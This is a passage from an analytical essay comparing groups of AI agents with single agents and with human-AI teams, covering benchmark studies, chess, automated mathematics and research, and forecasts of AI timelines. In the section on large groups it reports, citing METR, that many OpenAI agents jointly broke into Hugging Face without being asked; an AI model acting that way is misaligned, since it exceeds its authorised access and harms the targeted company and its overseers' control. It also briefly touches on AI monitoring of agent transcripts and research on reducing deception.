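A coordinator avoids most of this reading, but it has to give good instructions. One early version of Anthropic's tool started 50 workers for a simple question. In another case, vague instructions about a shortage of computer chips led one worker to research the car industry's 2021 crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic also considers most programming a poor fit for groups, because fewer of its parts can run in parallel.

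Markets have the least evidence behind them. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of agents that interact economically, an idea the computer scientist Eric Baum explored in the 1990s. Genewein and colleagues suggest that auctions and prices could coordinate vast numbers of agents. A market should be most useful when agents differ in skill or cost. Copies of one model would bid about the same, so their bids would be little help in deciding which agent should do the work.

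### A comparison on six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much broader comparison than Anthropic's. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who studied debates inside reasoning models.) They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of multi-step tasks, keeping the instructions and tools the same. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of group: a coordinator with workers, agents that debated each other, a hybrid of the two, and independent agents whose answers the software joined together without a vote. One model became unavailable before the last two sets of tasks, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement.

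These are the average success rates on five of the six sets.

| Task | One agent | Coordinator with workers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 61% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 51% | 49% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 33% |

On the sixth set, which involved typing commands to operate a computer, one agent succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 28% for a coordinator with workers.

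Financial analysis divides naturally among several workers, since one can read company filings while another follows regulatory news and a third assesses the effect on operations. Making an object in Minecraft has no such natural division. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, placed the materials and made the wall in three turns. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes no time to look up, and another to check an inventory that all of them could see, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

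On average, groups scored 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results ranged from 70% worse to 80.8% better. The average depends so much on the choice of tasks that it is almost meaningless. With three more tasks like financial analysis, groups would have scored better on average than single agents.

The comparison may also have been unfair. Kim and colleagues say they gave groups and single agents the same total number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. Yet they report that groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's token budget, and that groups whose members communicated had about a fifth to a third as many successes per thousand tokens as the single agent. These statements are hard to reconcile. If the groups did use more tokens, their losses look even worse, and the extra tokens may explain part of their gain in financial analysis.

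Kim and colleagues also conclude that groups stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, because the possible improvement is then too small to outweigh the overhead of coordination. On software faults and computer commands, this rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set. But debate between agents still helped with office tasks, where single agents succeeded 63% of the time. The statistical evidence for the threshold also weakened when the researchers accounted for having only six sets of tasks.

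If the rule holds even roughly, groups lose their advantage on one task after another as models improve, and keep it only on harder tasks. If single systems stopped improving, the tasks they fail at would stay hard for them, so groups would keep their advantage on those tasks. Tests run while models are improving could therefore underestimate what groups would add during a plateau.

### One agent with the same thinking budget

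Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled for computation more directly. They tested four models from 2025 on questions that require several facts in a row, such as where an author was born and who governed that place at the time. Each model answered alone and in five kinds of group, and each group was given the same total number of thinking tokens as the single agent.

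With 500 thinking tokens, single agents averaged 39.0%, debates 38.0%, and chains of workers who each did one step 37.6%. With only 100 tokens, debates averaged 37.0% and single agents 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela say such a small budget produces essentially no reasoning. They conclude that a single agent matches or beats groups at every larger budget, but their table shows an exception. Gemini 2.5 Pro with 500 tokens scored 60% alone and 66% in a debate on one of the two sets of questions. They warn that limits on Gemini's thinking are unreliable. A single agent tended to show much less thinking than it was allowed, while a group showed more because it called the model several times.

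They also give a theoretical reason to expect groups to do worse. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent has in front of it, and M a message that another agent writes from C. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. So an ideal reader of C will do at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

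The inequality doesn't measure the computation needed to extract information, and real agents don't extract everything from what they read. For example, the number 8633 determines its prime factors, but a message giving them as 89 and 97 still helps an agent that hasn't worked them out. With equal computation, though, the single agent could have done that computation itself, so this objection only shows that a group need not do worse than a single agent.

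A better objection is that models use long contexts badly, missing or confusing facts in them. Tran and Kiela accept that groups can catch up when this happens. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the trade-off by making an agent's chance of failing a step depend on how much text it has to attend to and how much thinking it can do. The paper also describes other researchers' proof that a group's relative advantage grows without bound as tasks get deeper, although such results rest on different assumptions about information, communication and computation.

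Both sides can be right, as a small example shows. Suppose a single agent has a 1% chance of failing at each of its first ten steps, rising to 2%, 3% and 4% in each following set of ten as its context fills up. In a group, each agent does ten steps with a fresh context and has a 1% chance of failing at each step, but each handover between agents has a 10% chance of losing something essential.

| Length of task | One agent succeeds | Group succeeds |
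|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 90% | 90% (no handover) |
| 20 steps | 74% | 74% |
| 40 steps | 36% | 49% |

If 20% of handovers failed, the group would score only 34% on the longest task, below the single agent. The single agent can also hand over to itself by writing notes, clearing its context and continuing from the notes. Anthropic's coordinator already saves its plan this way because its context holds only 200,000 tokens. A fair test should let the single agent do the same, which might remove much of the group's advantage on long tasks.

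### Work that agents can't divide

Even a perfectly organised group can only speed up the parts of a job that it can divide. If a share p of the work is divisible, n agents finish it

1/((1 − p) + p/n)

times as fast as one. Take a job that needs 100 hours from one agent, 80 of them divisible. With 100 agents, the 80 hours shrink to 48 minutes, but the other 20 hours remain, so the job takes 20.8 hours and is 4.8 times faster. Ten agents would already make it 3.6 times faster, and a million could not make it more than five times faster.

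Coordination further reduces the benefit of large groups. If the coordinator needs six minutes to instruct each agent after the first, 100 agents finish in 30.7 hours, slightly later than ten agents would. A model that worked twice as fast would also halve the time spent on the part of the task that can't be divided, which adding agents can't shorten.

The formula is about speed. Dividing the work among agents doesn't reduce the total, so a group can finish much sooner than a single agent and still show no advantage at equal computation. Anthropic's tool cut the time for complex searches by up to 90% by running several workers and several searches at once. The speed is useful, but it doesn't mean that the group can answer questions a single agent couldn't answer if given more time.

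### Shared mistakes

A vote helps only to the extent that agents make different mistakes, as the earlier example of the 11 judges showed. Correlation, ρ, measures how far their errors go together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. If n agents each make an error with variance σ², their average has the variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

The average of n independent agents' estimates would have variance σ²/n, so a group whose errors have pairwise correlation ρ is equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents. This formula is exact for averages and a good guide for votes.

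| Correlation | 10 agents are worth | 100 agents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.3 between agents, ninety more agents add about half an independent vote. Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, so their correlation is probably substantial, though it will vary by task.

Longer thinking by a single agent also stops helping at some point, so the fair comparison is between the lowest error rate a single agent can reach and the lowest a group can reach. In an example from *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, repeated attempts sometimes all fail together, so the group's error rate can't fall below ρε, where ε is the error rate of one attempt. If ε is 30% and ρ is 0.3, the group's limit is 9%. If a single agent still fails 15% of the time however long it thinks, a large enough group will beat it at the same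 cost. If longer thinking can lower the single agent's failure rate to 5%, no group can match that, however large.

Voting can work extremely well when agents vote on small steps. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* cites a group that completed a million-step task without an error by treating each step as a separate job, and adds that no single agent comes close. An agent that got 1% of steps wrong would make about 10,000 mistakes in a million steps. If nine copies voted on each step and their errors were independent, they would have about a 99% chance of finishing without a mistake. But if one step in a thousand misled every copy in the same way, the group would make about 1,000 mistakes, and adding copies wouldn't help. The method also needs someone to know in advance how to break the task into small steps, which is often the hard part of research.

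Voting is less useful when agents act on the world than when they only answer questions. Kim and colleagues note that on short programming problems, groups keep improving as they grow, and five agents reached 89% on one test. In longer tasks, each agent changes files or gathers different facts, so the agents' understandings of the task soon diverge. Kim and colleagues cite research in which these understandings overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. They also cite a finding by Smit and colleagues that debate doesn't reliably beat the simpler method of sampling several answers from one model and taking the most common.

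### Mixed models and specialists

Different models should share fewer mistakes, but a mixed group may have to include weaker members. Suppose the strongest model is right 80% of the time and votes with two others, and all three make errors independently. If the other two are each right 75% of the time, the majority is right 86% of the time. If they are each right only 60% of the time, the majority is right 74% of the time, and the strongest model would do better alone.

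Kim and colleagues tested 13 groups that mixed stronger and weaker models on finding information on the web. Under a coordinator, mixed groups scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than groups of only the stronger model. The one exception was with Anthropic's models, where a weak coordinator with strong workers scored 42% and an all-strong group scored 32%. In all three model families, having strong workers mattered more than having a strong coordinator. In debates, mixing raised scores by 2 points, which the researchers attribute largely to the stronger member. Thirteen groups on one kind of task are too few to settle whether diversity helps, but there is little sign so far that it makes up for lower ability.

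Specialisation could be a better source of diversity, but developers usually create specialists by giving copies of one model different instructions. Tran and Kiela tested such a group, with two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic. An instruction to be sceptical gives a copy no knowledge that the others lack. With 500 thinking tokens, the group averaged 36.5%, compared with 39.0% for one agent without a role.

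A real specialist would have different training, or tools and information that the rest of the group can't use. Kim and colleagues leave groups of separately trained specialists to future work. Testers could check whether specialisation is real by swapping the agents' roles. If the agents labelled "chemist" and "lawyer" do each other's jobs as well as their own, the group gains only from dividing the work. The comparison should also include a single agent with all the specialists' tools and documents, since the gain might come from those.

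Groups can also fail because roles are unclear. Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure in groups of agents. Kim and colleagues, who build on that work, sort these into three families: poor specification of the task, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. Better organisation can reduce all of these. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the rate of coordination failures was 1.8% under a coordinator and 12.4% in the hybrid groups, which had the most complicated rules.

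### Large groups in practice

Controlled tests cover only small groups. Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to nine agents and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer when the agents debated. They fitted a formula to their results in which going from two agents to four multiplies the number of turns by about 2.8. They expect that, under a fixed budget, each agent in a group of more than three or four will have too little left for reasoning.

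*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from the book in which Fred Brooks warned that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. In the paper's tests of building web applications, each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight, but the total kept rising as groups grew. For example, if one agent working alone uses 100 units and each of eight uses 60, the group uses 480. Agents therefore shared the work most efficiently at that group size, but this doesn't show whether a group's results justify the extra tokens.

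Developers may still choose much larger groups when time matters more than money. Genewein and colleagues point to recent work by Toby Ord and others on how adding agents produces a faster result at a higher total token cost, and how this tradeoff depends on the task and the group's organisation.

Groups of agents are well suited to translating a program from one programming language to another. The old program defines what each part of the new one should do, agents can translate many parts at once, and tests can compare the two versions. Genewein and colleagues cite a port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in which AI converted about 500,000 lines of code from Zig to Rust in under two weeks.

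Large groups of agents don't always need a human organiser either. According to METR's investigation, many of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, though nobody had asked them to work together.

Neither case shows what a single agent could have done with the same computation. At ten tokens a line and 50 tokens a second, one agent could write the port's 500,000 lines in about 28 hours, so most of the two weeks must have gone to other work, such as reading, testing and correcting. It would be fairly simple to compare the group with a single agent that had good notes and the same total budget. The single agent might finish the port months later with equally good code, in which case the group would have added only speed. If it lost track of the program and never produced a working version, the group would have done something a single agent could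 not do even with extra time and computation.

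## Measuring what people add to AI systems

The group claim gives people a part in future progress, so it holds only if agents achieve more with people than without them. Most studies of people and AI instead measure whether people achieve more with AI, and the two results can differ. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of a set of cases right on its own, a person gets 70%, and the two together get 85%, with the person making the final decisions. The pair scores 15 points higher than the person alone, so a manager comparing staff with and without AI would call this a success. But the pair scores 5 points lower than the AI alone, which counts against the group claim.

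The loss comes from the person overruling right answers. In an example with 1,000 cases, AI alone gets 900 right. If the person corrects 40 of the 100 errors but changes 90 right answers to wrong ones, the pair gets 900 + 40 − 90 = 850 right. Helping gets harder as AI improves. Someone who corrects 40% of the errors of a 90% accurate system helps only if they change fewer than 40 of its 900 right answers (4.4%) to wrong ones. With a 99% accurate system, they have to change fewer than 4 of 990 (0.4%).

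A weaker partner can still be useful, though. If the two make their errors independently, both are wrong in only 3% of cases, so a judge who always knew which to believe would get 97% right. Dividing the work can achieve some of this gain. Suppose the system can pick out 100 cases in which it has low confidence, and it gets only half of them right. If the person decides just those cases and gets 70 right, the pair scores 92%.

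### Experiments with people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. The paper expressed every result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary.

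People with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would score higher than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, with an average g of −0.23 (95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as in a diagnosis, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as text or an image, combinations did slightly better (0.19), though with only 34 comparisons the gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, since a person can supply the idea and AI can fill in the routine detail.

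It mattered even more which partner was stronger. Combinations gained when people were better than AI (0.46) and lost when AI was better (−0.54). One research team ran the same experiment on several tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a 2026 review, similarly attributes the loss to a failure of "trust calibration". Telling people how confident the system was, or why it gave its answer, made no significant difference on average.

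In more than 95% of the combinations these experiments tested, AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but three experiments are far too few to rely on. The analysis also left out tasks that people or AI can't do alone, where a combination should help most.

Most of the AI in these experiments classified or predicted things rather than generating text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Again, people did better with AI than without it (0.53), but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the larger loss doesn't show that people have become more of a hindrance.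 Only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, included AI working alone. The analysis also included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test models that are no longer the best.

Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work. That fits the example of the unsure cases, but the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for how many they tested, and they call for controlled experiments.

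People and AI also divided the work in the 2026 analysis itself. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers chose the question, set the rules for including a study and checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. They admit that these checks were small.

### Chess teams

Chess has a longer record of people and programs working together. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov wrote that the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

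Kasparov also described a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Teams of people and programs dominated even the strongest programs playing alone, and a good player with an ordinary laptop beat the chess supercomputer Hydra. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who finished ahead of grandmasters. The amateurs can't have been better at chess than the grandmasters, and Kasparov credited their method of getting the computers to examine the right positions deeply enough.

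At that time the best programs were only about as strong as the best people. As programs improved, the teams' advantage became harder to detect. Kevin Kelly reported in *Wired* that in a 2014 tournament, teams won 53 games and programs alone won 42. If both kinds of entrant played equally often and were equally strong, a split at least that uneven would happen about 30% of the time.

So people clearly added strength in 2005, and may or may not have done so in 2014. The results don't show more exactly when people stopped adding strength. Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use programs, doesn't show this either, because nearly all top-level games now end in draws, and a draw can't show whether the people contributed anything. But people certainly have less opportunity to contribute than they did. Magnus Carlsen at his best would have scored only about 2%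 against the strongest program of 2020, and a player that much weaker would rarely be right to overrule the program.

Chess therefore suggests that human skill can stay useful for some years after AI matches the best people, but not indefinitely. The chess evidence doesn't cover choosing goals, because the rules already define what counts as winning.

### Licklider and Malone

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected partnership between people and computers to be temporary. For his 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, he tracked his working time and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, for example by finding information or plotting graphs. He proposed that computers do this work while people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results.

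Licklider conceded that machines alone would eventually do most thinking better than people, but he expected a fairly long period before then in which people and computers working closely together would make the main intellectual advances. He cited an estimate that machines would not solve important military problems by themselves before 1980. That left about 5 years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". The partnership has already lasted decades longer than estimated, but that is not evidence that it will be permanent.

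Thomas Malone, the founding director of MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence, sees a lasting role for groups. In his 2018 book *Superminds*, he proposed adding computers to the groups of people who do most things now. People would supply the general intelligence that machines lack, and machines would supply knowledge and specialised abilities. He contrasted this with the way people usually imagine the arrangement, with computers doing most things and "humans in the loop" where necessary.

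This argument has a weakness, because AI developers are trying to build general intelligence. Malone also makes an argument that doesn't depend on what machines lack. He told Asian Management Insights that however much computers can do, people will probably still want to set the computers' goals and judge the results by human values. Malone and Licklider could both be right, because Licklider's forecast is about who does the thinking. If agents did all the thinking in a company and people chose the aims, the company would still be a group of people and machines.

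Malone's view therefore requires less than the group claim. A company that uses AI is a mixed group whether or not its employees improve the results. The group claim holds only if removing the people makes the results worse. Both meta-analyses, which Malone co-wrote, show that just adding a computer to a group often fails this test.

### A mathematician and a flawed proof

Laboratory experiments mostly use short tasks with known answers. Research projects last longer, and the people in them are experts. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of an expert adding something. It describes a Google system for working on open mathematical problems. A coordinating agent agrees on the aims with the user, then starts other agents that search the literature, write programs, attempt proofs and review one another's work. When these agents get stuck,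 the coordinator can ask the user for help.

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open question about finite groups, a type of algebraic structure. The question is whether every finite group has a description in which removing any one rule would make the group infinite. One set of agents tried to prove this and another tried to disprove it. An AI reviewer found a flaw in the attempted proof, and the system marked the proof as incorrect. Lackenby noticed that the failed proof contained a very clever strategy, and the reviewer's criticism made him realise how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof that every finite group has such a description.

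The strategy came from the agents and the repair from Lackenby. But nobody ran the agents for longer without him, so we don't know whether they would have found the repair themselves. Google also chose which cases to present, and Zheng and colleagues say that other users found the system less helpful. The mathematician Gergely Bérczi, who succeeded with it, gave it a detailed note on the problem and on methods he had already tried. He expects skill in using such systems to make a big difference between mathematicians.

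In a test by Epoch AI, the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) in FrontierMath's Tier 4 without human help. The Gemini model it is built on had scored 19%. The difference shows the effect of the agents and their extra computation, not of a mathematician's help. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on a corrected version of Tier 4. Open problems are different from benchmark problems, but AI may soon be able to fill the kind of gap that needed an expert in May.

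Google's AI co-scientist, announced in 2025, does similar work in biology. A scientist describes a research goal, and agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. In one test, the system took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had already reached that explanation through years of experiments, but had not published it. They chose the question, and the system could read their earlier papers. They also supplied the physical evidence, since only their experiments showed that the suggestion was right.

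### Research with and without a fixed score

Two 2026 studies gave research projects to agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether the agents needed people.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared AI agents with people at alignment research, which aims to make AI behave as people intend. Teams of five agents had up to 48 hours to find training methods that would reduce one of ten faults, such as deception or flattery, in a small model. Automatic tests scored each method. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass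 it.

The contest was uneven because the agents could see their scores and try again, while the researchers got one attempt. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. The study comes partly from Anthropic, which makes the model the agents used.

A second experiment in the same study tests the group claim more directly. The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets of runs did about equally well, so adding a human idea at the start made no clear difference. But all the agents had read the published literature, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are useless. Leaving aside the cost of the chips for training, a researcher cost $150 an hour and an agent about $4 an hour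 in model use. To justify its price, an hour of human advice would therefore have to help more than 37 extra hours of an agent's work.

People still made an essential contribution by choosing the tests. When agents worked towards a single test, their methods didn't carry over to others, but they did when the agents had to improve on three to five tests of the same fault at once. In this kind of research, much of the expertise goes into defining success, and agents can then search for methods that achieve it more cheaply than people can.

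In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research that had no fixed score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would a conference submission. The agent's papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

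The two agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors at this stage. But the agents lacked judgement. One planned to spend about 42 hours exploring the question but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small, weak experiments, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

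AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims when they should have started again. This suggests that developers could train agents on such reviews, provided the reviewers can recognise good work. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't check whether they can, since neither paper was good.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan are known for arguing that AI's effects will be gradual, so the result suits their position. However, they published the reviews, and a repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. A more important limit, for the claim about groups of AI agents and people, is that no agent received research advice from an expert during the work. An hour of advice on the second day might have fixed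 a paper's problems or changed nothing. Researchers could easily test this by giving half of the agents a fixed number of hours with an expert and spending the same money on extra computation for the rest.

### Who leads the work inside AI companies

AI companies have far more data on what people add to AI systems than outside researchers do, but they collect and interpret it themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI takes this as a sign that agents still need considerable steering. The figure doesn't show how many of those tasks would have failed without the intervention, because people also step in when they change their minds or want to save time. It also relies on judgements made by an AI classifier.

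By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. A day of agent time isn't equivalent to a day of human work, so agents didn't necessarily do three quarters of the research. Agents still did very little high-level planning. People set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to release a system.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share was below 1% in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. On more than 90% of the work,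 including that 26%, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction. It wasn't fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured.

The method makes the exact percentage uncertain. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would not be an independent check. The rise from below 1% is probably too large to come from rating errors alone, but outsiders can't confirm it.

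Even an accurate figure for the share of work that people direct would not measure what they add. People might direct 74% of the work because agents would fail without them or because the company wants to keep control. A person who supervises the other 26% might do nothing for weeks and then prevent one disastrous mistake.

### Which contributions will last

| What people contribute | Example | How long it is likely to last |
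|---|---|---|
| Skill | Filling a gap in a proof | Until AI is better at that kind of work |
| Research judgement | Seeing that an approach has failed | Probably longer, but not indefinitely |
| Goals | Deciding which diseases to study first | Indefinitely |
| Legal responsibility | Answering for a wrong diagnosis | As long as the law requires it |

Of the things people add to AI systems, skill is the easiest to measure and the least likely to last. Genewein and colleagues point out that if AI automates most cognitive work, the tasks that still need people will become bottlenecks, giving companies a strong reason to automate those too.

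Research judgement is a skill too, though people often think only humans can have it. For example, judging whether an experiment was too small to support its conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's values. AI can learn to recognise such faults, but probably more slowly than it learns programming, because experts disagree about research plans and feedback on them may take months.

Goals are different, because what people want is partly up to them. An AI system might predict better than a patient which treatment would satisfy her most, but she could still refuse it. However, choosing goals may take people little time, and it doesn't make the agents better at reaching them.

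Legal responsibility can keep a person in the group even if they don't improve the work. Vaccaro and colleagues note that when legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, it makes sense to ask only whether AI helps the person. A requirement that a doctor sign every diagnosis can remain after doctors can no longer correct the system. A legislature could also remove the requirement or make the company liable instead. So whether people keep this role depends more on political decisions than on progress in AI.

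People who are responsible for a group's work can also slow it down. According to The Decoder, human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each change, they can approve 48 in an eight-hour day, however many agents are writing code. Anthropic already leaves most checking of its agents' behaviour to AI. Mint reports that automatic monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and only about 50 of them reach a person.

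How long people's skills remain useful also depends on whether single AI systems plateau near human level. If they stall near the level of a typical person, experts will remain better than AI at many tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI. If single systems keep improving, people's skills will probably stop helping in one field after another, as seems to have happened in chess. People could still choose the goals and take responsibility for the results, but further gains in the group's abilities would come from the agents.

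## Turning the answers into a forecast of timing and speed

People often merge the forecast of when AI will reach human level with the forecast of how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. The second forecast depends mostly on which of the four positions is right. The periods in this table are rough inferences, because few supporters of these positions have given figures.

| Position | From human level to superintelligence | Leading projects | Signs by late 2028 |
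|---|---|---|---|
| Hard plateau | Many decades, or never | Many, as slower developers catch up | New models and groups both stop gaining on tests with room left, although spending rises |
| Soft cap | A decade or more | The few that can afford each step | Each gain costs several times as much as the last |
| Plateau of single systems, growth of groups | A few years if agents manage alone, decades if they wait for people | Many if agents with different owners cooperate, few if one huge data centre does better | Single systems stall, while groups with the same total computation solve harder problems |
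| Continued growth of single systems | Months to several years | One to several | New models working alone solve problems that defeated earlier ones at any budget |

Two years is long enough to find evidence against some of these positions but too short to confirm a plateau. For example, a slowdown on the Epoch Capabilities Index from 14 points a year to 10 would be about as large as the uncertainty in one model's score. Such a slowdown could be the start of a hard plateau or a soft cap, or it could just be an unlucky year.

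### How fast groups can grow

The third row covers such a wide range because groups of agents could grow much faster than human organisations, or hardly faster at all. Developers can try a hundred ways of organising agents, keep the best, and copy it exactly, as quickly as they can copy the agents themselves. People couldn't do this with courts or stock exchanges, which is partly why those took centuries to develop.

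People could slow groups down. Suppose a project has 100 one-hour steps for agents, and a person has to approve the work at ten points, taking two days each time. The agents' steps would take about four days in total and the approvals would take 20. Making the agents ten times faster would cut the project from 24 days to a little over 20.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the mismatch on a larger scale with a century of technological change happening in a decade. People would have as little time to respond as if change had kept its old pace but they were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Sped up by the same factor, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Institutions also have fixed schedules. The American drug regulator has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and its key meeting on the first Covid vaccine took place almost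 a month after the trial results.

The group claim says that people remain useful members. But the more a group depends on its human members, the more closely its progress follows their pace. A forecast of very fast growth through groups is therefore mostly a forecast about agents working without people, and it would count against the part of the claim that says people remain useful.

### One project or many

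In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether progress spreads or concentrates. Yudkowsky thought that recursive improvement could put a single project far ahead of the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks. He pointed out that a fairly small difference between chimpanzee and human brains had an enormous effect on what each species could do, and he doubted that rival projects could use one another's parts.

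Hanson replied that most ability comes from many separate pieces of knowledge and skill, which no single team could produce faster than everyone else combined. Firms buy, copy and leak improvements, so the whole economy tends to advance together. Farming and industry had each made the economy grow many times faster, and he thought another such jump could make it double within weeks or months. But inventing farming had not let any single town take over the world. The two men disagreed mainly about whether the gains would be concentrated in one group, so evidence that AI is improving quickly doesn't settle their debate.

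Events since then partly support both of them. Several companies now have models of similar ability, as Hanson's view would suggest, and Chan and colleagues cite a finding that openly available models lag the best closed ones by only four months. But much of today's progress comes from a few general models rather than thousands of specialised programs, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Neither foresaw that the leading projects would need data centres costing billions, which an unknown team in a basement could not afford.

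A small lead could matter more if progress accelerates. If one company's progress becomes ten times faster and a rival reaches the same point four months later, the leader will by then have made 40 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The rival can close that gap only if it can copy what the leader has found. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, warn that China could probably steal the training method for a very advanced system, and perhaps the model itself. Theft would be dangerous, but it would also spread the progress. The number of leading projects therefore depends on whether discoveries leak out of a company as fast as its AI makes them, and we can learn little about that from current rankings of public models.

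### Forecasts of when human level arrives

Forecasters give very different dates for human-level AI, partly because they are asked about different things. The main forecasts come from two surveys, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), and from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the forecasting site Metaculus, and the AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues).

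| Forecast | What has to exist | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | 50% by 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI that most of the panel agrees is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it happens |
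| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes a set of tests, including a two-hour Turing test and a robotics task | October 2032 |
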